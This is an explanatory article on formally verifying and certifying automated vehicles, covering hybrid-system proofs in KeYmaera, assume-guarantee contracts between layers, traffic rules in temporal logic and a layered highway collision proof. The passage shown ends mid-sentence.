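# Certifying AI systems by formal verification, layer by layer

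## What a proof of safety contains, and what a certificate adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases that were tried. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes how engineers have used it on railway systems, ground robots and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Self-driving cars are harder to verify, partly because some of their software is trained on data and partly because nobody can predict exactly what the driver in front will do. Certification, which is separate from proof, is an independent body's decision that a product complies with the applicable rules.

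Part of the argument for proof is the amount of driving that testing would require. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) cites a 2016 estimate by Kalra and colleagues that a self-driving fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, before its driving record alone could establish its reliability. Driving that far would take decades or centuries. Simulation is quicker, but *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) points out that neither road testing nor simulation can cover every situation that can arise in even a small operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design an automated vehicle).

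A verification result has three parts. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. The proof is the chain of reasoning that shows the model meets the specification, but it does not show that the real system behaves like the model.

### A car that must stop before a wall

Suppose a car is driving in a straight line towards a wall. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) teaches this example with a stop sign instead of a wall. The car's position is p, its speed is v, and the wall's position is S. The car can accelerate at A or brake at B. It moves continuously, so p changes at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a, the car's current acceleration. Its speed never falls below zero, because braking does not push a car backwards.

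The controller is a program that sets a to a new value at separate moments, at most ε seconds apart. A system that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions like this is a hybrid system. The controller and car also form a closed loop, in which the command changes the car's motion, sensors measure that motion, and the measurements determine the next command.

The specification is p ≤ S at all times. Differential dynamic logic, the notation behind the theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, puts the whole claim in one line:

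start → [(controller; motion)\*] (p ≤ S)

The semicolon means "and then", the star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the starting condition holds, no run of any length takes the car past the wall.

Braking from speed v at the rate B takes v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B) metres. At 20 metres per second with brakes of 5 m/s², to pick convenient numbers, that is 40 metres. The car can still stop in time as long as

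p + v²/(2B) ≤ S.

This inequality will serve as the invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. It is stronger than the specification, p ≤ S, because a car one metre from the wall at full speed satisfies the specification but cannot stop in time.

The controller must not break the invariant between two decisions, which means that checking the present stopping distance is not enough before it accelerates. Over the next ε seconds the car would travel a further εv + Aε²/2 metres, and the speed it gained would lengthen the braking distance by A/B times as much again. Quesel and colleagues therefore permit acceleration only if

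p + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ S.

With A at 2 m/s² and ε at a tenth of a second, the extra term is about 2.8 metres, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 42.8 metres of road ahead of it to be allowed to accelerate. A controller without the extra term would still let the car accelerate with 41 metres left, and the car would then hit the wall at roughly 4 metres per second, even if it braked as hard as it could from the next decision on. A fixed safety margin would not solve this for every car, because the margin needed grows with speed and with ε.

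The proof that the better controller is safe has three obligations:

- **The invariant holds at the start.** Here that is simply an assumption about where the car begins.
- **Every round of the loop preserves it.** While the car brakes, p grows at the rate v and v²/(2B) shrinks at the rate v, so their sum stays constant. While the car stands still, nothing changes. While it accelerates the sum rises, but the test has already confirmed that after ε seconds it will still be no greater than S, and it was smaller at every earlier instant.
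- **The invariant implies the specification.** Since v²/(2B) is never negative, p + v²/(2B) ≤ S gives p ≤ S.

The argument covers every starting position and speed that meets the first condition, every sequence of accelerating and braking, and every positive value of A, B and ε, because the proof keeps all of these as symbols. Platzer describes the gain as a finite proof in place of uncountably many states. A test drive covers only one starting point and one sequence of commands. If the faulty controller usually braked early for the passengers' comfort, thousands of test drives could include no decision to accelerate within the dangerous 2.8 metres.

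One proof also covers many controllers, because the model does not specify whether the car accelerates or brakes when both are permitted. The theorem applies to any program that takes only the actions the test permits, however complex its method of choosing between them.

### How each part can go wrong

The tutorial gives an instructive example of a modelling error in a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. The modeller writes the speed limit into the equations of motion, intending it to trigger the controller. The proof succeeds, but it also succeeds for a controller that always accelerates, because the model now contains no state in which the car is above the limit. Quesel and colleagues repair the model by adding the motion above the limit, after which the proof for the faulty controller fails, as it should.

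Models also leave things out on purpose. A realistic account of braking includes brake torque, the car's mass, two kinds of friction and air drag. These would add five variables to the wall example, and the worst-case running time of the algebra grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The tutorial instead assumes only that the brakes deliver at least some minimum b, and replaces B with b in the invariant. This is a sensible simplification, but the theorem then holds only while the brakes deliver at least b. Xiang and colleagues note that such models also usually omit sensor error by treating the measured distance and the true distance as one variable, so a proof of this kind does not cover a car whose sensor is wrong.

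A proof can be correct even when the specification is wrong. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an automated air traffic controller that must keep the airspace free of conflicts and does so by grounding all aircraft. They propose also specifying a minimum level of traffic. Missing requirements are harder to catch when they seem too obvious to write down. For example, no rule requires a human pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, but an automated pilot needs a requirement like this.

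The reasoning in a proof can also be wrong. A verification method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. According to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), many of the techniques in that prover had predecessors that turned out to be unsound. Such errors are the main reason for having a computer check every step. Of the three parts, the proof is now probably the least likely to fail, because a computer can check it but can't check in the same way whether a model resembles a road.

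### Three families of methods

The wall example uses theorem proving. A person states the theorem and supplies the ideas that the software cannot find, often the invariant, and the software checks each inference and fills in routine steps. The results can hold for unlimited time and for symbolic values, but the work requires skilled labour. Fisher and colleagues list as a weakness that a failed proof yields no automatic counterexample, but some provers do produce them. When Quesel and colleagues removed the test on acceleration, KeYmaera produced a counterexample in which a car 23 units short of the stop sign, moving at a speed of 986, was almost 76 units past it a tenth of a time unit later. Theorem proving is currently used on driving software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the same loop of controller and motion,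 in KeYmaera X, to a vehicle that follows waypoints.

Model checking is more automatic. The software explores all possible executions of a model and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a step-by-step path to a state that violates the requirement. Engineers value the counterexamples for debugging. Large models are hard to check because the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables, and continuous motion makes this worse. No program can decide safety for every hybrid system, as Quesel and colleagues explain, so automatic tools restrict the systems they accept. Some allow only clocks as continuous quantities, and others allow only linear equations. Even with linear equations, a tool may never finish.

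Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which is every state a system can get into within a given time, and checks whether it includes any forbidden states. In the wall example, it would take a range of starting positions and speeds and compute every position the car could occupy over, say, the next five seconds. The exact set can rarely be computed, so the tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set doesn't touch the wall, the car won't hit it in that time, but an overlap may be a false alarm. These tools generally need numerical ranges and a time limit, whereas a theorem prover can work with symbols. However, they can handle complicated motion, which is why Zhao and colleagues single them out for automated driving.

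### Levels of driving, and contracts

Stopping before a wall is a small part of driving. SAE International, the engineering body that defined the widely used levels of vehicle automation, divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational levels in its summary *automated driving*. The strategic level is the choice of destination and route. The tactical level is the choice of manoeuvres, including when to change lanes, turn or signal. The operational level is the control of speed and steering from moment to moment. SAE excludes the strategic level from what it calls the dynamic driving task, and nearly all questions about collisions concern the other two levels.

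Software engineers divide the driving task slightly differently. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) describes mission, behavioural and motion planning as long-, medium- and short-term planning. Below these, a feedback controller continually compares the actual speed and steering angle with the desired ones. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) has the same hierarchy, in which motion planning produces a trajectory and control turns it into throttle, brake and steering commands. Trajectory planning and control together make up the lowest of the three levels here.

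Dividing the task helps verification only if a proof about one level can use results from another without proving them again. A contract makes this possible by pairing an assumption with a guarantee that the component delivers if the assumption holds. The wall theorem has this form. It assumes that the car starts with enough room, that the brakes deliver B and that the controller runs at least every ε seconds, and it guarantees that p ≤ S. Whoever designs the choice of manoeuvre can rely on this guarantee without working through the algebra, provided that every manoeuvre leaves the car enough room when the controller takes over. A layer here is one level of the task or of the proof that uses the guarantees of the level below without re-examining its details.

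### Components that come from training

Every line of the wall controller serves a requirement. For example, the test on acceleration is there to leave the car enough room to brake, and a reviewer can check whether it does. A learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, has no lines that can be matched to requirements in this way. It is usually a neural network, which computes its output through layers of weighted sums and simple functions, with the weights set by training.

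*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the problem with two small networks that have the same structure but different weights. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It may also approximate the maximum, but we can't tell from its weights whether it was meant to, and three outputs don't establish how it behaves on other inputs.

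The deeper problem is the missing specification. A network is a precise sequence of arithmetic operations, so in principle one can prove properties of it, but those properties must first be stated mathematically. For a classifier of animal pictures, one would have to define which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. The same is true of pedestrians. People can write down partial properties, for example that a small change to a picture must not change the answer, and requirements on the closed loop, such as p ≤ S, which do not refer to pictures. If a network estimates the distance to the wall, the car as a whole still has an exact specification even though the network has none.

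### Verification, validation and certification

Verification proves mathematically that a model or program meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification captures what people need and whether the model resembles the world. For the car at the wall, this would include measuring whether the brakes deliver B on a wet road and considering whether p ≤ S is the only requirement when another car follows close behind. Those questions can't be settled by proof. Zhao and colleagues call road testing, in a certain sense, the only means of validation, so even a fully verified vehicle would have to be tested on the road.

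Fisher and colleagues define certification as the determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, and they describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. The body normally works from evidence that the manufacturer supplies, often in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof can be one part of that argument, alongside test records and an account of how the engineers chose their assumptions. The certificate adds an outside judgement, by someone with the authority to refuse, that the argument and evidence as a whole are enough for the product and its intended use. An authority can certify a car without any proof, or refuse one with a valid proof because the proof assumes an overly optimistic braking force.

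Proofs are still hard to use in certification because regulators write their standards in prose, while a prover needs formulas. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues called it hopeless to expect existing translation software to turn existing standards into a clean formal specification. People must therefore do the translating, and checking that the formula means what the rule meant is again a matter of validation.

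## Dividing the driving task into layers joined by contracts

The wall proof covers one car, one controller and one manoeuvre. A proof about a car in traffic would also have to cover steering, other vehicles, the traffic rules and the software that chooses manoeuvres. Putting all of this into one model rarely works, because most verification methods can handle only systems of moderate size, as Sharf, Besselink and colleagues note in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020). Engineers instead divide the task, prove properties of each part, and then prove that the parts fit together.

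### Three ways to divide a proof

Researchers divide driving by situation, by level of decision or by software component, and they use the word "layer" for all of these.

One way to divide the driving task by situation is to begin with simple traffic and build up. A well-known proof of highway safety starts with two cars, then extends the result to a whole lane and then to several lanes. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) instead sorts traffic into types of situation. It treats traffic as many small groups of vehicles that are close enough to see each other, with each group in one of a few configurations, such as merging into a road where other vehicles have priority. If the vehicles drive safely in every type of configuration, the traffic as a whole is safe. The list of types must be complete, because the proof does not cover a group that fits none of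 them.

Dividing the driving task by level of decision separates choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre and controlling the car's motion. A proof about motion takes the manoeuvre as given, and a proof about manoeuvres assumes that the car can carry them out.

Dividing the driving task by software component puts a contract wherever one module passes data to another. This is convenient for a manufacturer whose teams write the modules separately. Two components can also make decisions at the same level. For example, speed control and steering both determine how the car moves, and each affects what the other can safely do.

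### Reactions, rules and principles

The best-known division by level of decision comes from Fisher and colleagues, who distinguish three layers. The reactions layer is fast feedback control, like an aircraft's autopilot. The rules layer applies explicit rules to normal situations, as a pilot applies the rules of the air. The principles layer handles situations where no rule exists or where the vehicle should break one, and its counterpart in aviation is airmanship. The framework is a way of analysing a vehicle, and the vehicle's software need not have the same three parts. *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) also pairs each layer with a description of the vehicle's surroundings, and that description largely determines which methods engineers can use.

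| Layer | Task in a car | Description of the surroundings | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Holding speed, distance and lane | Continuous model of the expected environment | Theorem proving and model checking for hybrid systems, monitoring during operation, testing |
| Rules | Obeying traffic law | Discrete model of foreseen situations | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis of code, monitoring, testing |
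| Principles | Acting when no rule fits | None, because the situation is unexpected | Model checking of decision programs and monitoring, both at an early stage |

Not every machine needs all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner barely needs the principles layer, because it can switch itself off when something goes wrong. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that driverless cars essentially had only a reactions layer, while a human driver handled the rules and anything unexpected. A car needs all three layers if it has no human driver.

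The principles layer is the hardest to specify. Engineers can take requirements for the reactions layer from physics and for the rules layer from legislation, but nobody has written down what a good driver does in situations the rules don't cover. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting with principles such as "avoid harm to humans where possible". To turn this into a formula, someone would have to define harm, decide which actions count as possible given what the car can detect, and say what the car should do if every option harms somebody. They also suggest that the car should slow down if it perceives a high risk of collision or has low confidence in its perceptions. This is easier to formalise, but its value depends on how well the software estimates risk.

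In this layer, the reasons for an action matter as well as the action itself. A car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit has a different fault from one that speeds deliberately to avoid a crash, although both break the same rule. Some researchers therefore write the decision-making part as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so that a model checker can examine why it chose an action. An early study gave an unmanned aircraft a simple ethical ranking of outcomes for situations that its rules did not cover. Model checking can show that such a program always picks the option that ranks highest given its beliefs, but it can't show that the ranking is right or that the beliefs are true. A more basic problem is that the model being checked omits situations that nobody anticipated.

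### Route planning and collision avoidance on a building site

In *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues propose two layers for machines such as driverless wheel loaders. The static layer plans a route around known, fixed obstacles. The dynamic layer follows the route and avoids anything that moves or appears unexpectedly. A planned route is a series of straight segments, so the static layer can represent the site as a grid, which is simple enough for exhaustive verification. The dynamic layer needs differential equations for the loader's motion and a model of its control software's timing. For a model this detailed, Gu and colleagues used statistical model checking, in which a tool runs randomised simulations to estimate the probability that a requirement holds.

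They applied the dynamic layer to a model of an industrial prototype. The map was 55 by 55 units, with five fixed obstacles, two moving ones, and a third moving one that appeared during the run. From 36 runs, the tool computed a 95% confidence interval of about 0.903 to 1 for the probability of avoiding every collision, which is the interval for 36 successes in 36 runs. This is much weaker evidence than the wall proof because it is still compatible with a collision in nearly one run in ten.

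The static layer was only a concept at that stage, and the route planner ran inside the dynamic model. The planned route is clear of fixed obstacles, but the loader leaves the route whenever it has to avoid something. A contract between the layers would therefore have to require the dynamic layer to avoid fixed obstacles during every detour.

### The rule for joining contracts

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives a standard notation for contracts. The formula ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The simplest rule for joining two components is then:

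if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

The sign ‖ means the components run together, and "true" means no assumption is needed. Suppose M₁ is a steering controller that keeps the car in its lane as long as the speed stays below some limit, and M₂ is a speed controller that keeps the speed below that limit however the car steers. Together they keep the car in its lane. The proof about steering doesn't depend on how the speed controller works, so engineers can replace it with any other speed controller that satisfies the same contract.

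At each interface, engineers must show that the guarantee on one side implies the assumption on the other, at the same times and under the same conditions. If the speed controller guarantees the limit only on dry roads and the steering proof also covers wet ones, the rule does not apply. Assumptions that no component guarantees, such as a minimum braking force, remain assumptions about the whole car. Engineers may also replace a contract with one that assumes no more and guarantees no less, which they call refinement. Sharf and colleagues show that a computer can check refinement by linear programming, a standard form of optimisation, if the assumptions and guarantees are linear constraints, and they demonstrate this on a driving example with two vehicles.

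According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the main challenge is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees. An assumption must be strong enough to prove that the component relying on it is safe, but weak enough for another component to guarantee.

The simple rule does not cover components that rely on each other. Suppose the speed controller takes the speed limit for each curve from a map, and can locate the car on the map only while the car is in its lane. Its contract is that if the car is in its lane, the speed is below the limit. The steering contract is that if the speed is below the limit, the car is in its lane. A car that is speeding outside its lane satisfies both contracts, because neither assumption holds, so the contracts alone do not prove that the car is in its lane.

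An argument by induction over time solves this problem. It divides time into steps and requires two things:

- At step 0, the car is in its lane and below the limit.
- If both conditions have held at every step up to n, the speed controller keeps the car below the limit at step n + 1, and the steering controller keeps it in its lane at step n + 1.

Both conditions then hold at every step. If either ever failed, there would be a first failure, but both conditions would have held at every earlier step, so the contracts rule that failure out. The argument works because each guarantee relies only on the other component's earlier behavior. This is realistic, since controllers act on measurements taken a moment earlier. However, the proof must also account for the car's motion between steps, as the extra term in the wall controller does.

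The combined condition is an invariant like the one in the wall example, except that two components together preserve it. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) defines a contract as a condition A that a component may assume at all steps and a condition G that it must guarantee at all steps. The 2024 work on driving configurations also proves safety by showing that its contracts together form an inductive invariant.

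This form of induction suits requirements that something bad never happens, but it does not show that something good eventually will. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, and each car's contract requires it to go eventually if the other does. Both contracts hold even if the cars wait forever.

### A curve that links speed and steering

A car that takes a curve of radius R at speed v has a lateral acceleration of v²/R. Suppose engineers have proved that the steering controller keeps the car in its lane as long as this acceleration is at most 3 m/s². On a curve with a radius of 200 metres, v² must then be at most 3 × 200 = 600, which gives a top speed of about 24.5 m/s, or 88 km/h. The steering controller does not control the speed, so this limit becomes an assumption in the steering contract, and the speed controller has to guarantee it.

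The speed controller has to act well before the curve. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs (30² − 600)/(2 × 2) = 75 metres to slow to 24.5 m/s, so it must begin braking at least 75 metres before the curve. If C is the position where the curve begins and B is the braking rate, the invariant while the car is above the limit is

p + (v² − 600)/(2B) ≤ C.

This is the invariant from the wall example with a final speed other than zero. The delay between decisions matters here too. If the controller decides every tenth of a second and can accelerate at 2 m/s², it may accelerate from 30 m/s only if at least 81 metres remain before the curve.

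The speed contract must therefore itself assume that the car receives the position and radius of the curve early enough. Suppose the map gives a radius of 200 metres but the real radius is 150. The speed controller still slows the car to 24.5 m/s, but the lateral acceleration is now 4 m/s², so the steering proof no longer applies. Both controllers have met their contracts and the error is in the map, so the map needs a contract as well.

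Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, work out this kind of link between an adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping controller. They limit speed in a curve to v ≤ √(gμ/κ), where g is gravitational acceleration, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and κ is the curvature, or 1/R. (The limit of 3 m/s² above corresponds to a μ of about 0.31.) They added this inequality to the requirements for the whole car only when they divided the system in two.

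Each controller then depends on a quantity that the other influences. Nenchev and colleagues divide the range of each quantity into segments and compute a safe set for each segment, meaning a set of states from which some sequence of commands can keep the car safe from then on. They use the highest speed in each segment for steering and the sharpest curvature for cruise control, so each safe set is valid throughout its segment. For steering, a single safe set computed for the highest overall speed would also be sound, but it would rule out many states that are safe at lower speeds.

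According to their theorem, if such safe sets exist over the full ranges, verifying the two controllers separately is enough to establish the requirements for the whole car. They argue that this is not circular because the two verifications rest on independent conditions. Each controller still needs the other to stay within its range, but each check covers only a single time step, as the induction requires. The theorem also assumes perfect perception. If the road's curvature isn't known in advance, the speed limit generally has to be lower than the road requires.

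### Traffic rules as formulas

To verify a rules layer, engineers need traffic law in a form that a computer can check. Most of them use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give this example:

G(por → (sd U pos)).

G means "at all times" and U means "until". The other symbols stand for "a pedestrian is on the road" (por), "the car slows down" (sd) and "the pedestrian is on the pavement" (pos). The formula therefore requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. Even a rule this short can have unintended consequences. A stopped car can't slow down, so the definition of sd has to include standing still. The usual definition of "until" also requires the pedestrian to reach the pavement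 eventually, so a car that stays stopped for a pedestrian who never leaves the road breaks the rule.

This example uses linear temporal logic, which expresses only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, such as stopping within five seconds. Signal temporal logic adds conditions on measured quantities, such as keeping speed below the limit, and can also give the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule.

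Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, review attempts to translate traffic law into logic. Researchers have formalised German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking, and later the rules on right of way and traffic lights at intersections. Some have used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. These projects usually cover only part of the law, because encoding a whole traffic code is arduous. Translators also have to replace words with numbers. In one formalisation that Mehdipour and colleagues describe, a vehicle "accelerates" if its acceleration exceeds a chosen threshold, so changing the threshold changes the rule.

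Rules can also conflict, for example when a car has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. A rulebook ranks the rules so that the car breaks a less important rule to keep a more important one. Mehdipour and colleagues mention a possible ranking that puts keeping clear of pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above observing the speed limit. Rulebooks thus do part of what the principles layer does, at least for conflicts that engineers foresee. However, the ranking may conflict with the law. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they were writing, did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how closely automated vehicles should follow such rules.

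Contracts can also apply between road users. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, 2019) proposes specifying self-driving cars' behavior with such contracts, partly to help assign blame after an accident. A car would be at fault if it broke its guarantee while other road users were behaving as its contract assumed.

Once the rules are written as formulas, a model checker can verify a planner's decisions against them. Manas and colleagues describe a study that did this for automated driving, and Fisher and colleagues describe one that verified an unmanned aircraft's decision program against a subset of the rules of the air.

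### Checking a lane-change module at Zenuity

In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) examined a software module that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing to manage lane changes. The module receives requests from a strategic planner to move left or right, tracks the stages of the lane change, and sends commands to a path planner. The researchers checked one requirement, that the car always changes lane to the side it indicates.

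An earlier study had found that, under certain circumstances, a fault in this module could make the car signal right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. Such a fault undermines any proof about the layers below, because even a flawless path planner would steer the car into a lane that the software had not checked.

Selvaraj and colleagues tried three methods. The first used Supremica, a tool that analyses systems of state machines. They translated the module's MATLAB code into a state machine by hand, and added another that gets stuck if the car completes a lane change on the wrong side. The combined model had 1,522,117 reachable states. Supremica took less than a second to show that the model could get stuck, and it produced a 43-event counterexample.

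They also translated the code by hand into 250 lines of TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker. Here the requirement was the invariant that the car is never in the "finished" state with its indicator and its lane change on different sides. The model checker found a violation after five steps. This counterexample is shorter at least partly because one step in TLA+ can cover a whole function, which takes several events in Supremica.

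The third method was to rewrite the module in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language in which programmers attach contracts to procedures and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. A single contract for the whole module was not enough, so individual procedures needed contracts too. The tool proved most of these contracts, but not the one that contained the requirement. Its output did not show whether the code was wrong or the contracts were too weak. The counterexamples from Supremica and TLA+ suggest that the code was wrong, but an engineer using only SPARK would have had to investigate further.

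Selvaraj and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough for the module. Supremica and TLA+ are best for checking a design, but their results depend on how accurately somebody has translated the code. SPARK works on the source code itself and is good at finding errors such as division by zero, which are hard to model in the other two. The team would also have done better to divide the requirement into contracts for the procedures before writing the code.

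The tools were not hard to learn, but it was difficult to state the requirements formally and to decide how much detail to include, since a model that describes the surrounding traffic can quickly have too many states to check. Supremica and TLA+ also did not connect to the company's other development tools, so engineers would have to maintain a formal model by hand alongside the code. Counterexamples were the most useful result, and Selvaraj and colleagues suggest turning them into test cases. Their study covers one requirement of one module, and they doubt that the same methods would be enough for the path planner, the controller or the sensing software, which involve continuous motion and probabilities.

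## A layered collision proof, from two cars to a multi-lane highway

In *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars on a straight highway never collide if each of them follows one rule about the car directly ahead. The result covers any number of cars and lanes, and cars may join, leave and change lanes. They built the proof through four models: two cars in one lane, any number of cars in one lane, a lane that cars can enter and leave, and a highway with several lanes. Each proof after the first uses the previous result without proving it again.

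### Cars as hybrid programs

All four models are hybrid programs, the kind of program that stands inside the square brackets of differential dynamic logic. Besides the semicolon and the star from the wall example, hybrid programs have only a few building blocks:

- a := 2 gives a the value 2, and a := \* gives it any value at all.
- ?H lets a run continue if the condition H is true, and discards the run if H is false.
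- x′ = v, v′ = a & H lets time pass. The position x changes at the rate v and the speed v at the rate a, for any length of time during which H stays true.
- α ∪ β runs either the program α or the program β.

For example, a := \*; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) means "choose any acceleration between full braking and full power", because the test discards every other choice.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the logic with a deliberately unrealistic car. It can set its velocity v instantly, in either direction, and must keep its position p above zero. Its controller runs at least every T seconds and may choose any v for which p + Tv is positive. The claim is

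T > 0 and p > 0 → [(v := \*; ?(p + Tv > 0); motion)\*] (p > 0).

A prover breaks this formula down from the outside in. The star requires an invariant, which here is p > 0 (with T > 0). The prover then handles the steps inside the loop one at a time. It turns the test into an assumption that p + Tv is positive, and it replaces the motion with its solution, p + tv for some time t between 0 and T. This leaves only the arithmetic claim that if p and p + Tv are both positive, so is every number between them. Algorithms can decide any claim of this kind, though sometimes very slowly. If the program contained a choice α ∪ β, the proof would split in two, because the property must hold after α and also after β.

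According to *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), researchers have used this logic and KeYmaera on highway lanes, road intersections, variable speed limits, a distributed lift controller and surgical robots.

### Two cars in one lane

The smallest model has a leader l and a follower f, each with a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a. Four constants describe what the cars can do:

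- A is the greatest acceleration of any car.
- B is the hardest braking of any car.
- b is the braking that every car can at least achieve, so B ≥ b > 0.
- ε is the longest time between two decisions by the follower, including the time that news of the leader takes to arrive.

The leader may choose any acceleration from −B to A. The follower may always brake at a rate between b and B, so a human driver can override the system by braking. If the follower passes a test on the gap, it may choose any acceleration from −B to A. Once the follower has stopped, it may stay where it is.

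The invariant is a relation that Loos and colleagues call "safely behind". The follower is safely behind the leader if neither car is moving backwards, x_f < x_l, and

x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

The left side is the point where the follower would stop if it braked now, as in the wall example, and the leader's stopping point replaces the wall. The formula uses the worst case, with the weakest braking for the follower and the strongest for the leader. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the gap never falls below the smaller of its initial and final sizes, as long as the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower.

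Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with b at 5 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². The follower needs 900/10 = 90 metres to stop and the leader needs 900/16 = 56.25, so the follower is safely behind if the gap is more than 33.75 metres.

### The test before accelerating

A gap of 40 metres satisfies the invariant but is too small for the follower to accelerate safely. Suppose A is 2 m/s², ε is half a second, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² just after the follower decides to accelerate. By its next decision, the follower has covered 15.25 metres and is travelling at 31 m/s. Even if it brakes at 5 m/s² from then on, it hits the stopped leader at about 12 m/s.

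As in the wall example, the test has to allow for ε seconds of full acceleration, in which the follower travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. Its braking distance from that speed is

(v_f + Aε)²/(2b) = v_f²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv_f + Aε²/2).

Adding the distance it has already travelled gives the total distance the follower may need. In the worst case, the leader starts braking at the very beginning of the interval and stops after v_l²/(2B). The follower may therefore accelerate only if

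gap > v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) − v_l²/(2B).

In the example, this is 90 + 1.4 × 15.25 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres. The delay adds 21.35 metres, and the possible difference between the two cars' brakes adds the other 33.75. If every car braked at exactly 8 m/s², the test would require only about 19 metres. At 30 m/s, 55.1 metres is 1.8 seconds of driving, slightly less than the two seconds that many learner drivers are taught to leave. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules use a distance formula of the same form.

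The 2011 test is the same whether the follower wants to accelerate hard or only hold its speed. A moving follower that fails the test must brake at b or harder, which at a gap of 50 metres would mean 5 m/s² or more, and passengers would find that alarming. Prebet and colleagues refine the test by replacing A with the acceleration the controller has chosen. With the numbers above, holding a steady speed requires 48.75 metres, and braking gently at 2 m/s² requires 42.6. Their model also adds the length of a car to these distances, whereas the 2011 model treats cars as points.

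They also prove a matching theorem for a car that has to keep clear of one approaching from behind. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can up to a speed limit that neither car can exceed. The front car escapes by accelerating too.

### Proving the two-car theorem

The theorem for two cars is

safely behind → [(control; motion)\*] safely behind.

In words, if the follower starts safely behind the leader, it stays safely behind. The relation includes x_f < x_l, so the cars never touch. Nearly all the work is showing that one round of the loop preserves the relation.

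Loos and colleagues split this into fifteen cases. The leader can brake, coast or accelerate. For each of these, the follower can brake without taking the test, stand still, or pass the test and then brake, coast or accelerate. The most dangerous combination is a leader that brakes at B and a follower that accelerates at A.

To complete this case, KeYmaera needed an intermediate formula from the researchers and a little help with the algebra. The formula is the test with the elapsed time t in place of ε. It follows from the test because t is never greater than ε, and it shows that the follower still has enough room at each moment of the interval. The milder cases follow from the dangerous one because a leader that brakes less or a follower that accelerates less only makes the gap larger.

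### Any number of cars in one lane

A longer line of cars could bring new dangers. A car might be trapped between a leader that brakes and a follower that accelerates. In a closely spaced line, the cars' delays might also add up until one near the back has too little room to stop.

A proof for five cars would not cover a sixth, so the lane model uses quantified differential dynamic logic, which extends differential dynamic logic so that one formula can refer to all cars at once. In the model, x(i) is the position of car i, and L(i) is the car directly ahead of it. A stationary car marks the end of the lane.

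The proof first shows that each car i stays safely behind the car directly ahead, L(i). A car's controller uses only the car's own state and the position and speed of the car ahead, and it changes only the car's own acceleration. The proof can therefore drop every car except i and L(i) and apply the two-car theorem. The theorem still holds when L(i) is following another car, because it already allows the leader to brake and accelerate freely.

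The rest is algebra. If car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3, then

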